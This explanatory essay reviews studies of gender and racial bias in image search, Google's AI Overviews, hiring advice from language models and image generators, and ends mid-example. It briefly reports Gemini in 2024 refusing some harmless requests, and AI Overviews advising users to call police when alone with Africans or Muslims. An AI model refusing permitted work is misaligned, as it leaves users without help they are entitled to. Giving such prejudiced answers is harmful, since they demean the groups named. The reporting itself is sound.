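After a 2015 study reported that women made up only 11 per cent of the people in Google's image results for "CEO", Google said that it had fixed the problem, according to the University of Washington. By early 2022, the share of women in those results roughly matched the real share of CEOs who were women. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (Feng and Shah, 2022) tested whether the improvement extended to other searches.

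### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

Feng and Shah chose ten occupations, including biologist, cook, nurse and truck driver. They searched for each one with and without the words "United States" on Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex. They saved up to 200 pictures per search, more than 18,000 in total.

On Google, at least four of the first pictures for "CEO" included women, but those for "CEO United States" were almost all of men, and those for "CEO UK" were all of men. Bing showed the same contrast. On the four main engines, adding the country changed the share of women, especially among the first 50 pictures. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned different shares of women, although the difference shrank further down the list.

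One would expect this pattern if Google had adjusted the results for "CEO" but not its general ranking method. Shah told the University of Washington that he wanted a systematic fix instead of a "whack-a-mole" approach that deals with one search at a time. The 2012 change to Google's results for "black girls" was similarly narrow.

The two searches may also draw on different kinds of pictures. "CEO" on its own fits stock photographs of models in suits, and photo agencies may have added more women to their collections. "CEO United States" may bring up news photographs of the people who run large American companies, few of whom are women. The same ranking method could then produce both pages of results. A researcher could check this by sorting the pictures into models and real executives and comparing the share of women in each group, but Feng and Shah did not. They also had no earlier results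 for "CEO United States", so they could not tell whether that search had improved too.

It is also unclear how directly Google was responding to the 2015 study. Feng and Shah write that Google acted after the study attracted attention, but the Pew Research Center found that women were still only 10 per cent of the chief executives pictured in summer 2018. So most of the change probably came at least three years after the study, unless Pew searched for a version of the job title that Google had not adjusted.

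### A score for the whole list

To compare lists of pictures, Feng and Shah needed a score that takes account of their order, because most people look only at the top. They chose the real workforce as their target. For the first k pictures, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

D(k) = W × ln(W ÷ w) + M × ln(M ÷ m)

W and M are women's and men's shares of the workforce, and w and m are their shares of the first k pictures. D(k) is zero when the shares match. The bias score is the average over every possible stopping point in a list of N pictures:

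bias = [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(N)] ÷ N

The first picture affects every term in this sum and the last picture affects only one, so the top of the list matters most.

Suppose that women are 30 per cent of an occupation and 1 of the first 10 pictures shows a woman:

D(10) = 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

With two women among the ten, D(10) falls to 0.028, and with three it is zero.

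The formula fails when the first k pictures include no women, because it then divides by zero. Feng and Shah do not explain how they dealt with this, but one of their tests suggests that they replaced a share of zero with 0.0001. They scored an artificial list of 100 women followed by 100 men against a target of equal numbers and got 2.046, which is what the formula gives with that substitution and natural logarithms. If they used the substitution throughout, a run of men at the top of a page raises the score sharply. In the example above, each place before the first woman would add 2.15 to the sum, 14 times as much as a place where women make up one in ten of the pictures so far.

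### Three ways to reorder the pictures

Feng and Shah then tried to reduce the bias by re-ranking the pictures that the engines had returned. They designed three algorithms:

- The epsilon-greedy algorithm goes down the list and, with a probability of ε, swaps each picture with a random one below it. It needs no gender labels or employment statistics.
- Relevance-aware swapping is also random, but it mostly leaves the top pictures alone, on the assumption that the engine put the most relevant ones there. The picture in place i of a list of L pictures has a weight of (1 − i ÷ L) ÷ log₂(i + 1), and its chance of a swap is ρ × (1 − weight). With 200 pictures and ρ at 0.6, the first picture has a 0.3 per cent chance of moving in its turn and the tenth a 44 per cent chance.
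- The fairness-greedy algorithm uses the workforce figures and a gender label for every picture. It keeps the first picture where it is. For each later place, it works out which gender is further below its target so far and moves up the highest-ranked remaining picture of that gender.

The third algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose again that women are 30 per cent of the workforce, and that a search returns eight pictures, of which numbers 1 to 6 show men and numbers 7 and 8 show women.

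| Place | Women in the places above | Gender below target | Picture placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | no check | 1 (man) |
| 2 | 0 of 1 (0%) | women | 7 (woman) |
| 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | men | 2 (man) |
| 4 | 1 of 3 (33%) | men | 3 (man) |
| 5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | women | 8 (woman) |
| 6 | 2 of 5 (40%) | men | 4 (man) |
| 7 | 2 of 6 (33%) | men | 5 (man) |
| 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | women | 6 (man), as no women remain |

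The new order is 1, 7, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6. With 0.0001 in place of zero, the bias score falls from 1.63 to 0.28. Nearly all of the remaining score comes from the first position, because one picture alone cannot give a 30 per cent share of women.

### What re-ranking achieved

The table shows bias scores for five of the ten Google searches that included "United States" and the average for all ten. For the two random algorithms, it gives the results with the most swapping.

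| Occupation | Original | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.6) | Relevance-aware (ρ = 0.6) | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Average of all ten | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.035 |

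The fairness-greedy algorithm reduced the score for all ten occupations. The random algorithms made little difference on average, and epsilon-greedy swapping raised the score for six occupations. The University of Washington lists "CEO United States" among the searches where all three algorithms succeeded. But the score after epsilon-greedy swapping varied by about 0.087 from run to run, three times the average improvement. With less swapping (ε = 0.2), the average score was slightly worse than the original.

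Random swapping mixes the top of a list with the rest of it, so it helps only when the rest has a better balance. On an artificial list of 100 men followed by 100 women, it cut the score from 2.046 to 0.102. But if a real search returns 10 women among the first 100 pictures and 10 among the second 100, the first page will still show about 10 per cent women on average after any amount of random swapping. A swap can also raise the score by replacing the only woman near the top with a man.

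Even the fairness-greedy algorithm can only rearrange the pictures that the engine has retrieved. If an occupation is 80 per cent women and a search returns 120 pictures of women and 80 of men, the algorithm can fill the first 150 places with 120 women and 30 men, which is 80 per cent women, but the last 50 places will all show men. The full list is 60 per cent women in any order. Feng and Shah accept this because more than 90 per cent of users never go past Google's first page. A more severe shortage affects the earlier pages too. This would explain the small improvement for primary school teachers, although the score does not show which gender was scarce.

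A search engine could retrieve more pictures before it reorders them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Douglas Guilbeault found that women were underrepresented in online images, but that every occupation in his study had ample pictures of both women and men. If so, a shortage of pictures need not prevent a search company from meeting its target.

Feng and Shah also compared their algorithms with FA*IR, an older method that requires a minimum share of one group near the top of a ranking. It did better than the fairness-greedy algorithm for primary school teachers (0.085), but it raised the score for police officers from 0.049 to 0.088. Its published setting of 0.5 suggests that it was meant to produce equal numbers. If so, a score based on the workforce puts it at a disadvantage.

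The published results cover only gender balance, not how much less relevant the top pictures became or whether users would have noticed. A picture of a woman moved from 150th place to 2nd may match the search poorly.

### Labels for the pictures

The most effective of the three algorithms depends on gender labels, which software often gets wrong. Feng and Shah tested five labelling services (Amazon Rekognition, Luxand, Face++, Microsoft Azure and DeepFace) on Google's pictures for 20 searches. They compared the share of women in each service's labels with the share in labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Three workers labelled each picture.

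Only Amazon's service was acceptable, and only when it found faces in more than half of a search's pictures. For those searches, its estimate of women's share differed from the workers' by less than 15 per cent. For the rest, the researchers used the workers' labels. At 50 cents for every 50 pictures, labelling 4,000 pictures three times would have cost about $120. This is cheap for a study, but a search engine would have to label every picture it might show.

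If the labels are less accurate for darker-skinned women, the algorithm would also give too many of the places for women to lighter-skinned women. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, 2022) showed that someone could also deliberately make a fairness-aware ranking favour light-skinned men by changing pictures in ways too small for people to see.

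If Google used inferred gender to rank pictures, it would also contradict its 2020 position that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. Feng and Shah acknowledge that their reliance on binary labels is a limitation.

### Later tests of image search

Another audit, by Ulloa and colleagues, also found that small changes to a search affected the results. Adding "intelligent" to "person" reduced women's share of the pictures on both Baidu and Google. They ran identical searches at the same time from 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and California, because results can vary between places and even between users in the same place. Feng and Shah do not describe repeating searches in this way, so some of the smaller differences in their study may be due to chance.

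*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches before the Swiss federal elections of 2023. Women were about 39 per cent of the people pictured in each of two rounds of searches. Even searches for women candidates returned as many men as women. Women's share of the pictures was only weakly related to their share of the official candidate lists, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation would have been much stronger if the pictures had reflected who was standing for election.

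Image searches now underrepresent men in some professions. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) reports that men were 64 per cent of the eye doctors in search engine images, compared with 73 per cent of eye doctors in the United States and 71 per cent in Canada. The paper suggests that hospitals and universities may promote diversity in the pictures they publish, which could have changed the results without any fix by search companies.

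None of these studies repeated Feng and Shah's searches, so they cannot show whether the results for "CEO United States" have improved since 2022.

### Answers written by AI

For many searches, Google now shows AI Overviews above the links. These are short answers that a language model writes using web pages. Fixing how Google ranks links does not necessarily improve these answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that nearly 30 per cent of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, and that 11 per cent of the claims in the overviews lacked support.

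AI-written answers to plain questions about occupations can avoid the gender bias found in image search. *It is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT gave mostly gender-neutral answers to questions about pay, duties and education for various jobs. This is an easier test than image search because an answer about a chief executive's salary need not mention gender, whereas a photograph shows a particular person.

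When language models invent people, a gender imbalance returns, though often with women overrepresented. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the characters in more than 80 per cent of the stories for 35 occupations, while men exceeded that share for only 5. Someone who tested a model only for a shortage of women would conclude that it had no gender bias.

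#### Race in AI-written answers

Answers about race and nationality have caused more obvious harm. Wired's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) describes AI answers that repeated figures from a discredited database of "national IQs". When asked for "Sierra Leone IQ", Microsoft's Copilot gave a figure of 91 and linked to a website that drew on the database. Microsoft replied that Copilot combines information from several web sources and links to them so users can look further. Google said the web has little good information for some very specific searches.

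Google had given a similar explanation for other bad answers in May 2024, in a blog post titled *AI Overviews*, where it called a lack of good sources a "data void". The explanation is plausible for a search such as "Sierra Leone IQ", because people who believe the IQ figures may have written most of the pages that mention them. But a company can decline to write an answer when it knows the sources are poor.

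In July 2026, users noticed that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google said the answer was "picking up particular web pages for this specific search" and that this did not happen for all queries. Google also said its teams would work on it.

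#### "I'm alone with a…"

A month later, users tested AI Overviews by changing a single word in their searches. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed a Reddit user's discovery on 20 August. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. Searches about Indians and Pakistanis produced similar warnings, while the search about a Briton returned a suggestion to make tea. Google replied that day that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements.

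According to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026), Google also said that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. Since every search contained the word, this can explain why warnings appeared, but not why they appeared only for some nationalities. After the reporters contacted Google, the answers about nationalities became neutral, but a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning. This gives Google's explanation some support, because it makes it less likely that prejudice in the model was the only cause. It also suggests that Google had at first repaired particular searches and left the safety flag in place.

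On 23 August a French comedian posted a video in which Google's answer about an Italian mentioned "charm" and its answer about an Algerian gave police numbers. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that by 26 August the same searches produced requests for more context or generic replies. The comedian may have searched before Google's first fix, or that fix may not have covered French.

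In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) describes getting a harmful answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, although other users had reported harmful ones about other religions. Mitra, who studies search technology, thought the answers almost certainly varied by place, time and user. Google might also be picking at random among several answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

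This randomness makes it hard to confirm a repair. If a harmful answer still appears in 10 per cent of searches, a tester who searches once has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The tester would need 29 searches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.953

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI search engines gave more positive or negative answers depending on the tone of the question. Hajdari reports that the French technology site Next ran the "alone with" test on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and all three described Romani people as dangerous. But only Gemini responded directly to the original statement. ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable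 answers only after Next rephrased it as a question, so a test that used only the original wording would have missed their bias.

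## Effects on users and on models trained on the same web, 2022 to 2026

Some psychologists think biased search results are part of a cycle. An unequal society produces biased pictures, a search engine displays them, and the people who see them make choices that keep society unequal. AI models add another route, because developers train them on pictures and text from the same web. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this cycle than for others:

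- From society to search results: countries with more gender inequality tend to have more men in their image results, but this is only a correlation.
- From search results to people: randomised experiments show that a page of pictures can change people's beliefs and their choices in imaginary hiring tasks, at least for a few minutes.
- From people back to society: the experiments did not observe any real hiring, and the longest follow-up was three days.
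- From the web to AI models: many models show the same biases as the web, but tests of their output cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of later adjustments by the company.

### Men in the results for "person"

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) compared Google's image results for "person" across countries. They chose this word because many languages use the same form for women and men. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis searched in each country's main language, using a service that makes a computer appear to be in that country. The assistant then counted the women and men in the first 100 results. This worked for 37 countries, and a second round that November covered 52.

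In Hungary and Turkey about 90 per cent of the people pictured were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and 30 per cent in Belgium. The researchers compared these shares with a World Economic Forum index that scores countries on the gap between women and men in work, education, health and politics. More unequal countries tended to have a higher share of men in their results, with a correlation of 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. Inequality therefore accounted for 22 and 25 per cent of the variation between countries.

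The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for women's share of each population. But inequality also tends to vary with a country's wealth, language and amount of online material, any of which could affect the pictures. The count was also unstable. For countries searched in both rounds, just three months apart, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.60. Random variation of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the true link may be stronger than reported.

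### Hiring a wig maker

The same researchers then ran three experiments with 395 people in total. In one, 130 Americans answered questions about four jobs that few of them knew, including peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). They then looked at a mock page of Google results for each job, which randomly showed either 90 per cent men, as in the results for Hungary, or equal numbers of men and women, as in those for Iceland. Afterwards, they said who was likely to do the job and to be hired for it, and chose between a female and a male applicant.

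| Answer | After a page with 90% men | After a balanced page |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is more likely to do this job | 31% | 58% |
| A woman is more likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Participant hires the woman | 39% | 64% |

Vlasceanu and Amodio report the first row directly, and the other rows are calculated from their test statistics. With about 260 answers for each kind of page, χ² = 4 × 260 × (share − 0.5)². For hiring after a balanced page, χ² was 19.9, which gives a share of 64 per cent. The two hiring figures differ by 25 percentage points, which matches the effect in the paper (0.246).

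Most of the change in the experiment came from the balanced pages, which weakened participants' assumption that the worker would be a man. Before seeing any pictures, participants named a woman as the likelier worker only about 39 per cent of the time for the jobs later shown on those pages. The pages with 90 per cent men made no statistically clear difference, because people already expected men.

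The other two experiments compared pages with 90 per cent men to pages with 70 per cent women. Participants again favoured the gender they had seen more of. Only one of the two experiments, with 258 of the 395 participants, included a hiring choice. The effect on that choice was 0.33, or about 33 percentage points if the scale is the same as before.

These effects are much larger than the shift of up to seven percentage points in the 2015 study of familiar occupations. The choice of jobs probably explains much of the difference. Most people have met nurses and read about chief executives, but someone who knows nothing about wig makers has little information beyond what is on the page. The participants also saw only a picture of each applicant, while a real employer would usually know the applicant's experience. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how pictures create a first impression,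 but weak evidence about hiring for well-known jobs.

### Pictures compared with text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested whether images are more gender-biased than text. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to label the gender of the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so the share of men is (score + 1) ÷ 2.

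For the 685 occupations that could be matched with official statistics, the pictures had an average score of 0.15, or 57.5 per cent men, compared with 0.08, or 54 per cent, for the workforce. This supports, across a much longer list of jobs, earlier findings that pictures underrepresent women on average relative to the workforce.

For text, the researchers measured how closely each category was associated with words such as "she" and "he" in a language model trained on Google News. Across 2,986 categories, the average score was 0.03 for text and 0.14 for pictures, so they describe the male bias in pictures as more than four times as strong. That ratio is imprecise because a word's association with "he" is not a percentage of men, and the researchers had to stretch the text scores to cover the same range as the picture scores. Other ways of scaling the text scores and other language models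 gave the same overall result.

They also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. The pictures leaned towards men by 0.025 more than these opinions did, only about one percentage point. The text leaned towards men by 0.084 less, so the pictures were closer to what people thought. The pictures may have influenced people's opinions, but the people who publish and choose pictures may also share the same expectations.

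#### An experiment with real searches

To test the effect on beliefs, Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to three groups, and 423 people finished the task. One group looked up 22 occupations in Google Images and uploaded a picture of each. Another looked them up in Google News and uploaded a written description of each. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on the scale from −1 to 1.

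People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, than those of either other group. Searching for text made no measurable difference. Some occupations changed more than average, such as "model", which scored −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

This experiment used real search results and mostly familiar jobs, so its results apply better to everyday searches than those from the mock pages. The random assignment also makes it good evidence that the pictures caused the difference. But the main measure counts a stronger association as more bias even when it is more accurate, such as when someone becomes more certain that most nurses are women.

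Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words for men with science and words for women with the arts. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, but not significantly stronger than the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is. They do not report asking about the occupations again, so it is unclear whether the effect on ratings lasted three days.

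### Younger women, older men

Even a page with equal numbers of women and men can misrepresent their ages. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all five sites, although US statistics show no systematic age gap between working women and men.

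For celebrities, the researchers could calculate real ages from dates of birth. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. If film studios prefer younger actresses, even an accurate collection of film pictures will reflect that preference, which makes this a case of historical bias.

The evidence that pictures distort reality comes from images of occupations, for which people estimated the age of each face. Official figures broke down age by gender only for five broad industries, not for single occupations. In services and production, working women were older than working men, but the men in Google's pictures looked older than the women.

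The paper's summary also says that the age gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings. The correlations behind this are very small:

| Feature of the occupation | Correlation with men looking older | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Status, as rated by the public | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Official measure of prestige | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Gap between men's and women's pay | 0.04 | 0.2% |

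With so much data, even correlations this small are unlikely to be due to chance, but an occupation's status barely helps predict the age gap in its pictures.

#### What the 5.46 years measure

The researchers also ran an experiment with 459 Americans in November 2023. Some searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. Others uploaded pictures of unrelated things before estimating the ages. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

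An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) said the study showed that image searches cause the perceived age gap to widen by 5.46 years. The experiment does not support that claim because, although participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations, they chose which picture to upload. Someone who already associated a job with young women may have been more likely to choose a picture of one.

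Comparisons with the control group give smaller figures. Age estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a difference of 2.39 years. Control participants already gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women, and this gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for occupations. The 0.84-year increase is the better estimate of what the searches added, though it too depends partly on which pictures people chose.

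The evidence about hiring is weaker still. Control participants recommended older recruits for occupations they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. These participants had not searched for any occupation, so the correlation is not evidence that pictures changed whom they would hire.

### Résumés and hiring advice from language models

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for the same 54 occupations. They supplied the name for 34,560 of the résumés, using 16 women's names and 16 men's. Other researchers had matched these names for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them, for use in an audit. On average, the women ChatGPT invented were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

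ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of age, so a 1.6-year age difference changed the score by less than a tenth of a point. The increase was 0.04 points per year larger for men than for women, which adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The bias is systematic, but a gap this small would matter only when applicants were otherwise almost equal.

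Newer tests show that hiring bias in language models can change direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on real job advertisements, using pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The table gives the difference in callback rates within these pairs, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Model | White-identifying minus Black-identifying names | Men minus women |
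|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | no clear difference | −5.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | no clear difference | no clear difference |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-identifying names, and nine favoured Black-identifying ones. Most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training companies do after the initial training on web text first reversed the bias and then brought the models closer to neutrality. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test the effect of that later training, and only one of their models dates from 2023. They also point out that favouring women or Black applicants is unequal treatment.

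Their test could not have detected the bias in the résumés ChatGPT wrote, because both applicants always had the same age and experience. A model could treat two finished résumés equally and still give a woman fewer years of experience when it writes her résumé.

A model may also treat women and men differently after admission. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) had three language models assign imaginary students to teams for a programming project. Given only names, all three were more likely to put women in interface design and men in core development. GPT-5.2 had the strongest bias. Women were also more likely than equally qualified men to get front-end roles, which involve work on the part of a program that users see.

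### When Google's correction overshot

Developers of image generators, which make new pictures from written requests, must decide what mix of people to show, as developers of image search must. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of pictures of people in Gemini, its AI assistant. Users had asked for historical figures such as America's founding fathers and German soldiers of 1943, and Gemini had produced people of several races, including Black people in Nazi-era uniforms.

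Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August, first for paying customers.

The error came from applying one target to requests that needed different ones. A varied set of pictures is a reasonable answer to "a doctor", because any doctor would fit. The founding fathers were particular people, and a picture that changes their race hides that the country's early leadership excluded everyone but white men. The episode is evidence against a rule that ignores what the user asked for, but it does not show that every attempt at diversity produces such errors.

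### Image generators in 2026

Two years later, a test of a newer Gemini model found almost no racial diversity. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri generated 1,600 pictures each with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. He used four phrases that leave gender and race open, adding only the word "photorealistic". Software labelled 96 per cent of the people from Gemini and 97 per cent of those from GPT as white. The two models differed sharply on gender:

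| Request | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Together, the two models produced 61.5 per cent women, which makes both look much more balanced than they were. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a shortage of women in its training data, but this is a guess, because he could not see Google's methods. He tested both models through services for developers, and the companies' consumer apps may add their own instructions to a request and so give different results.

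The labels came from DeepFace, a program that mislabelled many artificial faces of women in another 2026 test. If it made the same errors here, GPT produced more women than the table shows. The racial labels also matched the measured skin tones poorly. Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 on the ten-tone Monk scale, close to the middle, although DeepFace labelled nearly everyone in them white. Make-up and lighting may explain part of the mismatch. Very dark skin was almost absent from both models' pictures by either measure.

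#### Pictures of people at work

Image generators often show too few women when asked for pictures of people in a given job. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable generator, on 20 occupations. Depending on the version, women's share of the pictures was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the American workforce. For example, women were 48 per cent of scientists but only 1 to 18 per cent of those in the generated pictures. In Google's image results for 685 occupations, the average shortfall was only 3.5 points. The comparison is rough because the lists of jobs differ, but it suggests that these generators do more than copy the balance of pictures online.

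The newest of the four versions had the smallest average shortage, but 98 per cent of its pilots were men, a higher share than in any earlier version. All four are old by late-2026 standards.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more recent product, the commercial image generator Midjourney. Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, most of them jobs in which women are the majority. A generator that always shows a job's majority gender exaggerates stereotypes to an extreme, because it turns a majority of 60 per cent into 100 per cent.

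Entezami and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 for pictures based on university courses in software engineering. Pictures of groups were generally diverse, but people shown alone were mostly male and light-skinned. Men make up about 74 per cent of American computer science undergraduates, so a mostly male set could match the student population. The difference between the group and single-person pictures suggests that testing only one kind could miss a bias.

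*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared generated pictures with population statistics for places, occupations and surnames. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people whom software classified as white to a greater degree than two other generators did, and its pictures had lighter and more uniform skin tones.

#### Attractive faces and real candidates

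An image generator can show the right number of people from each group and still make some groups look better than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Dennison and colleagues tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 with prompts that did not mention looks. Three programs trained to predict whether people would find a face attractive gave their lowest average scores to the faces generated as Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian.

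Such programs can reproduce the prejudices of the people whose ratings they were trained on, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. The programs' bias therefore cannot explain the whole gap in the generated pictures.

They then ran a hiring experiment with 570 Americans. People who had seen AI-generated faces rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interview. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. The researchers had selected the generated faces for their attractiveness, so an ordinary sample might have had a smaller effect. The result applies to real candidates in general and does not by itself show that women or Black people are harmed more than others.

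### Whether the effects last

The case for a cycle depends on what happens between one search and the next. Suppose that someone correctly believes that 27 per cent of chief executives are women, and that every page they see shows 11 per cent. Suppose also that each page moves their belief 7 per cent of the way towards what it shows, close to the weight in the 2015 study. If nothing fades:

belief after n pages = 11 + 16 × 0.93ⁿ

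One page would lower the belief from 27 per cent to 25.9, and thirty pages would lower it to 12.8 if their effects accumulated. If the effect of each page wore off before the next search, the belief would return to 27 per cent every time. The experiments measured beliefs soon after a single session, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Some evidence counts against a large cumulative effect. Participants in the 2015 study were already surrounded by such pictures, yet their first estimates of women's share of each job were good. Colleagues, news and personal experience may correct impressions left by search results. The evidence is limited because Google's pictures were also roughly accurate for nearly half of those jobs.

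A better test would show different search results to randomly chosen users for several months and then compare their beliefs and job choices. A search company could do this easily, and outside researchers could ask volunteers to install software that changes the order of their results. But a change in someone's beliefs might not affect whom they hire, since employers also see qualifications and must follow anti-discrimination law.

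AI-generated pictures could extend the cycle if people publish them and developers use them to train later models. Guilbeault and colleagues warned in 2024 that image generators might spread social biases more widely. To measure the effect on later models, researchers would have to train similar models with and without the generated pictures and compare the results, but the audits of 2026 tested only finished products.

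## The dispute over technical fixes, 2017 to 2026

By the end of 2019 the argument over biased AI had two recognisable camps, which Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers". The fixers, who included most large technology companies, wanted to correct the software. The blockers argued that AI should not be used in some high-stakes decisions. Many writers in the dispute fit neither camp, because they accept some repairs but object to particular uses.

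### Correcting software and correcting people

The economist Mullainathan (2019) made the best-known case for technical fixes in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a New York Times column comparing two studies he had co-written. One was the hiring experiment from which Sweeney took some of her names. For that experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months collecting job advertisements, faxing invented résumés and setting up voicemail before they had any results. They found that employers on average preferred applicants with white-sounding names, but they could not tell which firms discriminated.

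The other study examined software that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which Mullainathan wrote with Ziad Obermeyer and two colleagues, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness, but the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that corrected it.

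Mullainathan concludes that bias in software is easier to find and fix than bias in people. A researcher can test what a program would do with hundreds of thousands of patients, and an engineer can update it, whereas training people to overcome unconscious bias has a modest effect at best.

His comparison depends on unusual access, since Obermeyer's team had the algorithm, its training data and the patients' records. Sweeney and the Gender Shades auditors had none of these, so they could detect unequal results but not establish the cause. Outsiders can often find bias, but they usually need the help of the system's owner to choose the right repair.

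The system's owner also has to want the repair. The health software's manufacturer cooperated, but British police forces lobbied against a measure that reduced the bias in their face searches, because it gave them fewer suspects. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sell automated screening for hiring. The companies say their customers' diversity figures are rising, but Manish Raghavan, who led the study, replied that recommending more people does not guarantee "you are recommending the right people".

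### A perfect predictor of past hiring

Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied to a firm, and 150 in each group could do the job well. The managers hired all 150 of those men but only 50 of those women. The firm now wants a model that predicts whom its managers would hire.

The firm first trains a model on a sample of its records that includes few women. This model predicts every man's result correctly. It rejects 20 of the 50 women the managers hired and selects 40 they rejected, so it is wrong about 60 of the 500 women, or 12 per cent. The firm then adds the missing women's records and gets a model that makes no mistakes.

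| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 150 | 150 |
| Managers' choices | 150 | 50 |
| Early model's choices | 150 | 70 |
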